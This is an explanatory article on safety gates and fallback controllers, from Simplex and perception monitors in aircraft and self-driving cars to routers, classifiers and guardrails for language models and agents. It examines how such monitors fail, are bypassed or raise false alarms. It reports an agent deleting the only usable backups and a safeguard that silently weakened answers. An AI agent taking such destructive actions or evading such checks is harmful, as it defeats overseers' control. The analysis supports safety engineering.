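ASTM's first worked example is a ground-collision avoidance system. The F-16 fighter has one called Auto GCAS, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has lost consciousness. It rolls the wings level and pulls up. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees at 200 m/s and can pull up along a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres. It loses 293 metres before it stops descending, and another 141 metres if it takes a second to roll upright first. The gate therefore has to act at least 434 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the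 terrain map and the aircraft's position. But it can't act much earlier, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose.

### When there is no safe fallback

The most serious objection to Simplex is that many tasks have no simple action that is always safe. A car in a corridor can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Pulling over is safer, but the fallback then has to recognise lanes and other cars, which may require learned perception that the design was supposed to make unnecessary. The rover avoided this problem because its fallback needed only laser distances, while the camera images went to the untrusted side. A surgical robot may have no simple, safe action, since stopping halfway through an operation can be as dangerous as continuing.

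A human can serve as the fallback under F3269, but people need time to react. If a driver takes two seconds to brake, the car in the example travels more than 20 metres further, so the gate has to act at about 32 metres. ASTM notes that its design won't suit every use. The coverage rule that Nagarajan and colleagues describe requires designers to keep the system out of any situation for which they can't find a fallback. This keeps the guarantee sound but may rule out the tasks people wanted a complex controller for.

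Some researchers want to apply a similar design to far more capable AI. In proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", a gatekeeper would let an AI system take an action only after a proof that the action meets a formal safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. The British research funding agency ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop such gatekeepers. They would face the same problem as the delivery robot's gate, where the proof held for the model but the real wheels slipped. They would also need models of things much harder to describe than a robot's motion.

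In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a more limited role for large AI models in vehicles and robots. The models would help interpret sensor data and draft specifications, and independent tools would check their output wherever people can define what counts as correct. While the machine is running, a Simplex gate could still hand over to a verified controller. Their gate would work with an explicit description of objects and distances instead of raw images, so that engineers can state what it has to check. They acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into this description, and they want it to mark uncertain or missing information. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet show that such a gate would work.

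If an AI system only proposes actions, the gatekeeper can always block them. This is safe when nothing bad happens in the meantime, for example when the system has proposed a new drug that nobody has started taking. But if the system runs a power grid, blocking its next command may withhold an adjustment needed to prevent a blackout. The gatekeeper would then need another controller that can keep the grid stable, and would have to hand over before the grid reached a state that controller couldn't stabilize.

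## What happens when the gate misjudges the situation?

A gate can follow its rule exactly and still select the wrong sub-policy, because it works from sensor readings and not from the situation itself. There are four common causes:

1. Two situations that call for different sub-policies produce the same inputs.
2. The perception software, which turns raw sensor data into a description such as "cyclist ahead", gets the description wrong.
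3. The situation is one that no sub-policy can handle.
4. The gate relies on the same faulty sensor or model as the controller it should be checking, so both go wrong together.

If the gate is a large network, investigators may find it hard to work out afterwards which of these happened.

### When different situations look the same

A shiny wall can give the racing car's scanner the same reading as a real opening. If the car should turn in one case and drive on in the other, no gate that sees only this reading can get both right, however well its designers train it. The designers can add another sensor, let the gate use earlier readings, or write a sub-policy that is safe in both cases.

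*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that allows for this ambiguity. Its example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position. A program uses models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, but not of the camera or the network, to work out which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. During operation, a monitor can check the network's estimates against these sequences.

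Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, each steering command moves it one metre sideways, and it leaves the taxiway when it is three metres off. Whenever the network outputs "left of centre", the controller steers right. Three of these estimates in a row would take the aircraft off the right-hand edge, so the monitor has to step in at the third. It can do this without any information about whether the aircraft was ever left of centre. But if the aircraft may have started one metre to the right, the monitor can't distinguish between the two starting positions, so it has to step in at the second estimate.

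The monitor must always allow for the worst state consistent with its observations. Having fewer signals never lets it permit more sequences and often forces it to permit fewer, so ambiguous inputs tend to cause more interventions. Păsăreanu and colleagues also use the network's measured errors to estimate how often the monitor would intervene. Like a Simplex gate, the monitor relies on a model of the motion and needs a safe fallback, such as stopping.

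### Measuring how often perception is wrong

TaxiNet is a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system for this kind of taxiing. It uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report that TaxiNet gets the heading right for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

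They turned these errors into a probability that the aircraft goes more than 8 metres off the centreline or points more than 35 degrees away from it:

1. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 15 states.
2. For each state, they counted how often TaxiNet gave each possible estimate, separately for bright and dark images. When the aircraft was near the centreline and pointing roughly straight ahead, TaxiNet got this right in 964 bright images and put the heading more than 11 degrees to one side in 44. In dark images, the counts were 499 and 621.
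3. They converted the counts into probabilities and combined them with models of the controller and the aircraft. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the total probability of all the estimates that make the controller steer the aircraft from s to s′.
4. They followed these probabilities for 20 steps of constant lighting, which they call a scenario. For each starting state, this gives the probability b of failing and the probabilities A of ending in each of the other states.

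Scenarios can then follow each other in any order. The probability of failing in either of two scenarios is b₁ + A₁b₂, which is the chance of failing in the first plus the chance of getting through it and failing in the second.

The table shows the highest failure probability across two scenarios, assuming the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting near the centreline and pointing roughly straight ahead.

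| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure comes from measuring TaxiNet's errors on all the images together. It is ten times the figure for bright conditions and not much more than half the figure for dark ones.

Watson and colleagues also studied a small racing car in a simplified simulation, where it moves from cell to cell on a grid. A network estimates the car's position and heading from 21 laser distances. The car fails if it hits the edge of the track or takes more than 30 steps to finish a segment. Under a similar starting condition, the failure probability was at most 6.9% for four right turns, 33.8% for four left turns and zero for four straights. A right turn, two straights and a left turn gave 51.4%,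 but changing the final left turn to a right turn gave 6.0%. They suggest that a designer might accept this car on a clockwise loop but should improve it before it drives a counterclockwise one.

When this controller receives the car's true state and starts a segment facing straight ahead, it completes every sequence of segments, so most of the failures presumably come from perception.

For tracks whose layout is unknown in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a starting condition that still holds after each segment. The guarantees for the segments then multiply, as they do for sub-policies run in sequence. For tracks with left turns, the lowest bound they found on the failure probability per segment was 74%, which rises to 93% after two segments. Without left turns, it was 13%, which rises to 75% after ten. They note that these bounds are loose and that the models are highly simplified.

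The car study assumes that the gate always identifies the segment type correctly. Suppose a real gate chose wrongly in up to 2% of segments and every wrong choice caused a failure. The bound for four right turns would rise from 6.9% to 14.9%, and gate errors would account for more of it than driving errors. The 2021 racing-car proof by Ivanov and colleagues covers periods when the gate has selected the wrong network, but it assumes that the scanner never misses a wall. Neither study covers a gate and a sensor that can both be wrong.

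The probabilistic method takes much less computation. Computing the summaries for the car took about six minutes on a laptop, and the method works for networks of any size because it only uses their outputs. But it assumes that the probability of each estimate depends only on the lighting or segment and the current state. Consecutive camera images look alike, so a real network may repeat a mistake. Suppose TaxiNet is wrong 10% of the time, and five mistakes in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. The chance that the next five estimates are all wrong is 1 in 100,000 if the mistakes are independent, but it could be close to 1 in 10 if the same shadow causes all five.

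### Gates that share the main controller's mistakes

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of model that a self-driving car needs. The local model describes what is currently around the car, and the domain model describes how the car and those things behave, including how quickly the car can brake. Engineers can write a domain model by hand and build a gate that uses it to check every planned path. But if the perception system misses a pedestrian, the local model won't include her, and even a flawless gate will approve a path that hits her.

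Perception is hard to check because the car usually has no independent knowledge of the world to compare it with. Engineers also can't specify exactly which pixels make up a pedestrian, so there is no contract to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby note that robustness checks like those on the Pong policies don't yet work for networks as complex as a self-driving car's object detector. Even if they did, they wouldn't show that the output is right.

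Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next 4.4 seconds, the laser scanner's classification changed several times between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so the software never determined where she was heading. A gate that relied on the same tracking would have had the same problem.

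A simple emergency brake avoids this dependence if it detects obstacles without machine learning. Engineers can check such a brake thoroughly, but it covers only some dangers and intervenes abruptly. In tests by the American Automobile Association, the automatic emergency brakes in current cars were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections.

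Designers can also give the gate its own sensors or perception software. These can be simpler than the main system's, since the gate may only need to detect that something is there and keep a safe distance from it. If each system misses a danger once in 10,000 cases and their errors are independent, both miss it only once in 100 million. But if the gate also misses the danger in 1% of the cases where the main system does, because those cases are hard for any system to interpret, both miss it once in a million cases, which is 100 times as often.

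Engineers can run both systems on the same difficult recordings and count how often they fail together. The count may show that their errors are linked, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible test can establish that the errors are fully independent. The hardest cases may also be missing from the recordings.

Waymo (2026) describes a separate AI-based layer in its self-driving cars that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. How well a layer like this protects against perception errors depends on where it gets its model of the surroundings. If it uses the main system's model, it can't recognize that a path would hit a pedestrian the main system hasn't detected.

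### What false alarms cost

Even an accurate gate will raise mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose a danger arises once in 10,000 steps, and the gate detects 99% of dangers but raises an alarm in 1% of safe steps. In a million steps, the gate switches to the fallback for 99 of the 100 dangers and in 9,999 safe steps, which is about 100 switches for each real danger. If the gate decides ten times a second, it interrupts the main controller about every ten seconds, although a danger arises about every 17 minutes.

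The fallback must therefore be safe to enter when nothing is wrong. Suppose every danger causes a crash unless the gate switches, and 1% of unnecessary emergency stops cause a rear-end collision. Over a million steps, the gate would prevent 99 of the 100 crashes that would happen without it, but its false alarms would cause about 100 others, so it would not reduce the number of crashes.

To reduce this to one false alarm per danger, the gate would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. Requiring two alarms in a row would achieve that rate if the errors were independent, and the gate would still catch 98% of dangers. But whatever caused the first false alarm will often still be there a tenth of a second later. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the switch, perhaps until the fallback can no longer recover.

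Another option is to try a milder response first. Bloomfield and Rushby write that nuclear power stations typically have a limitation system between the ordinary controls and the emergency shutdown. It brings the plant back into a safe range without stopping it, which makes shutdowns rarer. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest standard of proof.

They suggest a similar arrangement for cars. The main controller might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box that the car can drive over. The emergency brake, which can't classify objects, would then stop the car abruptly at the last moment. A safety system between the two could treat the object as an unknown obstacle and change lanes earlier. The main controller also has to avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would trigger the emergency brake, so an oversensitive gate can make the car drive worse even without intervening.

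### The Cruise car that pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's self-driving cars in San Francisco either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where they were. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Both responses are sensible in the right situation.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software classified the impact as a side collision and selected "pull over". The car then dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

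The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the causes, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the analysis with California's Public Utilities Commission. Exponent found that the software had recorded the pedestrian's position incorrectly, which contributed to the wrong classification. The collision rule treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it made no difference whether the software recognised her as one.

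The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where a pull-over is supposed to end. But the map also had an error in the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the position and moved the car on. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the wrong classification.

The car finally stopped when a different check, the system that monitors it for malfunctions, detected that its left rear wheel was no longer turning at the same speed as the others and triggered an immediate stop. This system didn't check for pedestrians, but it used wheel speeds, which didn't depend on the software's faulty record of the pedestrian's position.

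A gate can weigh how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely each explanation is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is under the car, and dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. A gate that acts on the most likely explanation would pull over, while one that weighs the harms would stay put unless the chance were below about 0.1%. To weigh the harms, the gate needs perception software that outputs probabilities instead of a single classification, and those probabilities have to be roughly right.

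Cruise recalled and updated the collision software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, gives the same number in its investigation summary. Cruise said a car with the new version would have stayed still in the October collision, but it didn't explain the new selection rule in the recall report.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the old software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be one every three and a half months to three years. Ordinary test drives are unlikely to reveal a fault this rare.

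### Unfamiliar situations and calls for help

A gate that picks the sub-policy with the highest score always selects one, even if none suits the situation, as with the racing car's gate at a junction. Its confidence can also be misleading. In MoËT, for example, if two trees score 2 and 1, the softmax gives the first a weight of 73%. If every input becomes five times as large, the scores rise to 10 and 5 and the weight to 99.3%. The gate can therefore be most confident in states far outside its training data.

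Designers can add a separate test for unfamiliar states. A gate that uses prototypes can abstain, selecting none of the ordinary sub-policies, when even the nearest prototype is too far from the current state. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a system that predicts its sensor readings and treats a large error as a warning. For example, a car may be following another vehicle that suddenly disappears from view. The cause could be a white truck that the car has failed to detect against the clouds, so the car can act cautiously before it identifies the cause.

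These tests can miss an unfamiliar situation if the perception system describes it as a familiar one. The Cruise car's software reported an ordinary side collision, so a gate with only this report as input would have had no basis for abstaining. The tests can also raise too many false alarms, since one that wrongly flags 1% of familiar states will interrupt the system constantly.

Sometimes a simple measurement is enough. For example, an aircraft that uses TaxiNet could measure the light and hand over to a pilot when it gets dark. But a light sensor can't detect other unfamiliar conditions, such as snow on the centreline.

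Bloomfield and Rushby also propose giving a car several verified backups, each for a different kind of driving. In traffic, the backup could use radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it could use cameras to look further ahead and control the speed. A detector would recognise the kind of driving and select the backup. This detector is another gate, so engineers would have to show that it is accurate enough. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough for them to do so.

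Handing over to a human works only if the human has time to respond. The Cruise car was moving again within about two seconds of its first stop. Fortune (2024) reported that by the time a three-second video of the collision reached the company's remote staff, the car had misclassified the collision and begun to pull over. Remote staff can help a stationary car that can't determine how to proceed, but a car in this situation needs a safe default it can use without waiting for them.

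Even when each car can wait, too many may ask for help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests came in faster than usual and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

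A moderate rise in requests can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 8. If an outage raises requests to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 10 minutes to answer. These numbers are invented, since Waymo gave no figures for its requests or waiting times. The average request rate on ordinary days doesn't predict this risk well, because an outage makes many cars uncertain at once.

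Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It is also revising its emergency procedures and first-responder training.

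The extra information should help a car distinguish a widespread power cut from a single broken light. But cars that ask for help less often have to decide more doubtful cases themselves. Waymo would need to measure how often those decisions are wrong, as well as how much shorter the queue gets.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Remote staff may have to move one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem, so an operator would have to simulate an outage across the whole fleet, with a realistic number of remote staff, and check how long the cars wait and where they stop.

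## Does the approach carry over to language models and AI agents?

The companies behind AI chatbots also rely on gates. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a large neural network that produces text piece by piece. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running commands on a company's servers. A gate in such a system may choose between whole models, between parts of one model, or between carrying out an agent's action and blocking it. The sub-policies are rarely simple, so oversight depends largely on whether engineers can test them and check the gate.

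### OpenAI's router

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined several models with a gate. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model took the harder ones. The gate, called a router, chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often the answers were correct.

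Nobody can read either model the way an engineer reads a decision tree. Engineers can still test each one separately, and OpenAI published separate results:

| Test | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to prompts about non-violent crime, worded to get around refusals | 93.4% | 99.5% |
| The same for prompts about violence | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Correct answers to short factual questions, without web access | 46% | 55% |
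| Sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.052 | 0.040 |

In the first row, the fast model gives an unsafe answer to 6.6% of the prompts and the reasoning model to 0.5%. If the router sent half of these prompts to each model, the system would give unsafe answers to about 3.6% of them. If it sent them all to the fast model, the rate would rise to 6.6%, even though neither model had changed.

The router broke down on launch day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that it had been down for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). His post, reproduced in full by Willison (2025), also announced changes to the router's decision boundary and a clearer display of which model was answering. Without that display, users can't tell whether a poor answer comes from a weak model or from a bad choice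 of model. The post doesn't give an error rate for the router when it was working.

Such a rate would be hard to define. In the racing car, the gate is wrong if it selects the left-turn controller on a right turn. But a router that learns partly from users' preferences may pick the fast model because people dislike waiting, and whether that is an error depends on what the router is for. The router did send more people to the reasoning model. According to Altman's figures, quoted in Willison (2025), its daily use rose from under 1% to 7% of free users and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers.

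OpenAI then announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company was re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models. The company estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms, and OpenAI says it has to accept some to catch a useful share of the real cases.

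According to the same announcement, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. These scores measure how a model responds once it has the conversation, not how often the router fails to recognise distress and leaves the conversation with another model.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching automatically to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported from the release notes. The change also ended the routing of distressed users on those plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI justified this by citing the new default model's better scores on safety benchmarks. If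 that model handles distress well enough, removing the gate removes the risk that it misses a distressed user. But overseers also lose a separate component to test and a record of when it acted.

### Falling back to a less capable model

Anthropic uses a gate more like the one in Simplex. It released the language model Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs. If a classifier triggers, a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, that model is currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity.

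In Simplex, engineers prove that the fallback is safe. Anthropic's fallback is another large language model. Based on tests of what each model can do, the company considers the fallback safer for these requests, mainly because it would be less useful to an attacker. The fallback also has its own safeguards and may refuse them.

A gate on a language model can wait until the last moment to block an answer, because an answer can't do any harm before someone receives it. A gate on a car has to act earlier to leave room to brake. The language model's advantage shrinks if the classifier triggers after the model has started to respond, because the user may already have part of the answer. It shrinks further for agents, whose earlier actions may already have had effects.

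At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. These trigger rates don't measure how often the safeguards make mistakes. If a gate triggers in 5 of 100 sessions, all five requests may have been dangerous or all five harmless, and the figure doesn't include dangerous requests that the gate let through.

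Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while refining the classifier. An update in August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The company checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

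The gate's threshold also depends on the model behind it, just as a car's braking threshold depends on its speed. Fable 5.1, released in September, is better at cybersecurity than Fable 5, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. The company says Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

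After a fallback, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so the system doesn't alternate between models with every message. If the user switches back, the gate may trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A web page can therefore trigger a fallback even if the user's message was harmless.

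Users now see a notice when the model switches, and a label shows which model answered. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), one of Fable 5's safeguards originally detected requests about developing advanced language models and made the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in its system card, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't have known whether the safeguard was responsible. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. An earlier version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the safeguard's original form, according to the changelog.

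### Experts inside one model

Many language models also contain gates. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores several blocks of the network, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word), and only the highest-scoring experts process that token. Designers do this mainly to save computation. The router is often simple, with one linear score per expert, but people can't easily interpret its input, which is a long list of numbers computed by earlier layers.

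*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) describes a model with 32 such layers. In each layer, the router picks two of eight experts, which allows 28 pairs, so a token can take any of 28³² (about 2 × 10⁴⁶) routes through the model. Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in particular topics but found no obvious ones. The routers handled biology abstracts and philosophy papers in much the same way. The clearest patterns concerned syntax, such as indentation in code.

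Some later work does show that some experts influence behaviour. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared which experts were active on pairs of inputs that brought out opposite behaviours, then switched the relevant experts on or off. Across six models, this raised safety scores by up to 20% and scores for sticking to a supplied document by up to 27%. These experts still aren't sub-policies with contracts, because each one only contributes to the processing of single tokens in one layer, and later layers work with the combined result.

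Gradient routing tries to put a behaviour in a known place from the start. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Gradient Routing*. Training normally lets every example adjust the whole network. With gradient routing, the designer decides which parts an example may change. In its simplest form, the update is

θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x),

where θ is the list of the network's weights, ∇L(x) shows how the error on example x changes with each weight, η sets the size of the step, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The mask m(x) contains a 1 for each weight that the example may change and a 0 for every other weight. Suppose the network has two weights, the entries of ∇L are 0.4 and 0.6, and η is 0.1. Ordinary training lowers the weights by 0.04 and 0.06. With the mask (0, 1), only the second weight changes.

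Cloud and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where an agent could end an episode at either of two kinds of square, only one of which the designers wanted it to reach. An overseer checked some episodes. In the others, the agent earned a reward for reaching either kind. The policy had one module for each kind of square, and the checked episodes updated only the matching module. After training, the designers ran the agent with only the module for the wanted squares. When few episodes had been checked, this method worked better than training on the checked episodes alone.

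The unchecked episodes could help because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a module has begun to produce a behaviour, further examples of it, even unlabelled ones, tend to strengthen the same module. This is useful to an overseer who can check only a small part of what an agent does, but the experiment used a tiny world with two clearly different outcomes.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to a small language model in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained it on Wikipedia, directed knowledge of biology into a chosen set of weights and then removed those weights. Retraining the model to recover the knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method for making a trained model forget. The removed weights were no easier to interpret than any others. The method let the designers control where the knowledge was stored, but they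 still had to decide which training texts counted as biology.

### Agents behind explicit rules

Rules are easiest to check when a language model writes them in advance and then plays no further part in control. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) does this for software that adjusts itself while it runs. A language model writes a list of rules for small examples of a problem. PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in a model of the system, then checks the list on other examples. Any check that takes longer than 900 seconds counts as not verified. The software uses a frozen version of the list. Engineers can ignore how the language model arrived at the rules, just as they can ignore the original network when they verify and run a distilled tree.

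The idea of checking an agent's plan before it acts is much older. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2011) gives each agent a plan with a finite number of states, verifies the plan, and verifies it again each time the agent changes it. If a change breaks a constraint, the program repairs the plan. Her main concern is speed, because an agent that spends too long on verification can't respond in time.

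*Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) also treats a controller as a short list of rules that can change. When a test detects a failure, the procedure adds a rule, deletes one or changes the order of priority, then tests the new list on simulation runs it hasn't used before. In a simulated inventory, some failures came from a lack of resources, and no single edit could fix them. Other edits helped but broke a limit, so the procedure rejected them. It did repair wildly fluctuating orders, which Garrone had caused by removing a smoothing rule. These results come from one simplified simulation, and finding a deleted rule is easier than finding one that nobody has thought of.

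Most agents use the language model to choose their actions as they run. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (2025) argues that whether engineers can verify such an agent depends partly on its memory. Existing methods can verify an agent with a finite number of memory states, or one that makes nested calls and returns from each in turn. If the agent has unlimited memory that it can read and rewrite freely, some questions about its behaviour are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. Designers can avoid this by restricting the agent, or they can leave it unrestricted and check each action it proposes.

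CUGA, an agent system from IBM, checks at several points. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe five:

1. An "intent guard" can block a request before the agent starts to plan.
2. A "playbook" adds instructions to the model's prompt.
3. A "tool guide" enforces how the agent may use each tool.
4. "Tool approvals" require a person to confirm high-risk actions.
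5. An "output formatter" filters the final answer.

These checks differ in strength. The approval step sits outside the model, so it can stop an action whatever the model produces. A playbook is weaker because the model may not follow it. The intent guard has to detect a harmful request, which is much harder than detecting that an agent is trying to use a particular tool.

A permission check can also approve a disastrous action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free up disk space. It finds a folder named "/backups/active/", assumes that "active" means backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the only usable restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

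He and Yu therefore require the agent to submit a contract listing the proposed change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, along with a signed record of what it has observed. A panel of language models from different families then votes on the proposal. Each model has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and can't change anything itself. The system weights votes by each model's track record and requires stronger approval for riskier changes. Some roles have a veto. An ordinary program checks that the votes are genuine and satisfy the voting rule before it carries out the change.

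*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by the company MSBAI that gives language models less authority. The system applies Simplex to a whole hierarchy of agents for work such as simulating aircraft and tracking objects in orbit. Trained models propose actions. A rules engine checks each important action against fixed physical limits, and a single violation blocks it, however good the proposal is otherwise. A validated physics program or other validated algorithm makes the final decision. Language models translate people's instructions into the system's internal format and help people review evidence.

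These three systems rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| System | What engineers can check exactly | What its developers measured | What remains a proposal or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUGA | Whether a required approval took place | No results in the published description | A healthcare scenario |
| Semantic quorum assurance | Whether the votes are genuine and satisfy the voting rule | Unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with one validator to 0.3% with the panel, at a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds | Proof that an approved change is safe, which is not its aim |
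| GURU | Whether an action violates a written limit | Completed simulations of new aircraft shapes rose from under 1% to 74% in 100 cases | Control of a small nuclear reactor |

GURU's 74% is the share of simulations that converged, meaning they settled on a stable result. It shows that the whole workflow is useful, but doesn't measure how often the rules engine would stop a dangerous action. GURU's division of authority also leaves room for an early mistake, because if a language model mistranslates an instruction, the rules engine and the physics program may correctly approve an action nobody asked for. Grosvenor and colleagues want people to approve consequential actions, which may catch such errors.

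He and Yu's result depends on whether the validators make different mistakes. If each wrongly approves 18.5% of unsafe changes and their errors are independent, three of them will all approve the same unsafe change only 0.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 18.5%. He and Yu estimate how much the validators' errors overlap from past decisions and require a mix of model families. However, they used 500 invented scenarios and left the ambiguous ones out of the safety results. A gate that rejected every change would also have an unsafe-approval rate of zero, so the rate means little without knowing how many safe changes the panel blocks.

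### A boundary that exists only in words

A formula defines "too close to the wall" for a braking car, so a solver can check every state at once. There is no such formula for "harmful request", because legitimate research can involve the same steps as an attack. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker could ask for help with these steps and call them ordinary research.

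More information doesn't always settle the question. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether a model's answers to people in distress were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging answers rather than routing decisions, but a gate for distress needs similar judgements. If two clinicians agree on 75% of cases, a gate that matched the first perfectly would match the second in only 75%, so its test score would depend on who had labelled the examples.

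The main obstacle to carrying the approach over is the lack of a formal boundary, which leaves engineers with no contract to give a solver. They can prove that a gate always runs, or that no action gets past it without approval, but they can only measure how often it makes the right choice.

**One approach is to write the boundary in words and add a margin.** Anthropic describes permitted and blocked content in a document it calls a constitution, asks experts to comment on it, and trains the classifier on data based on it. People can read and criticise the document, but the classifier makes the decision and may not have learned the document's rules exactly. Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. This resembles the over-approximation in reachability analysis, except that nobody can prove that a margin around "dangerous biology"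 contains every dangerous request.

**OpenAI judges the answer instead of the request.** It argues that choosing between answering and refusing works poorly for biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be harmless when a detailed one isn't. It trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible while keeping its answer within the safety policy. OpenAI reports that this made the model both safer and more helpful than one trained to refuse. The approach removes the need to guess what the user intends, but someone still has to decide how much detail is too much. In OpenAI's tests, other language models graded the answers.

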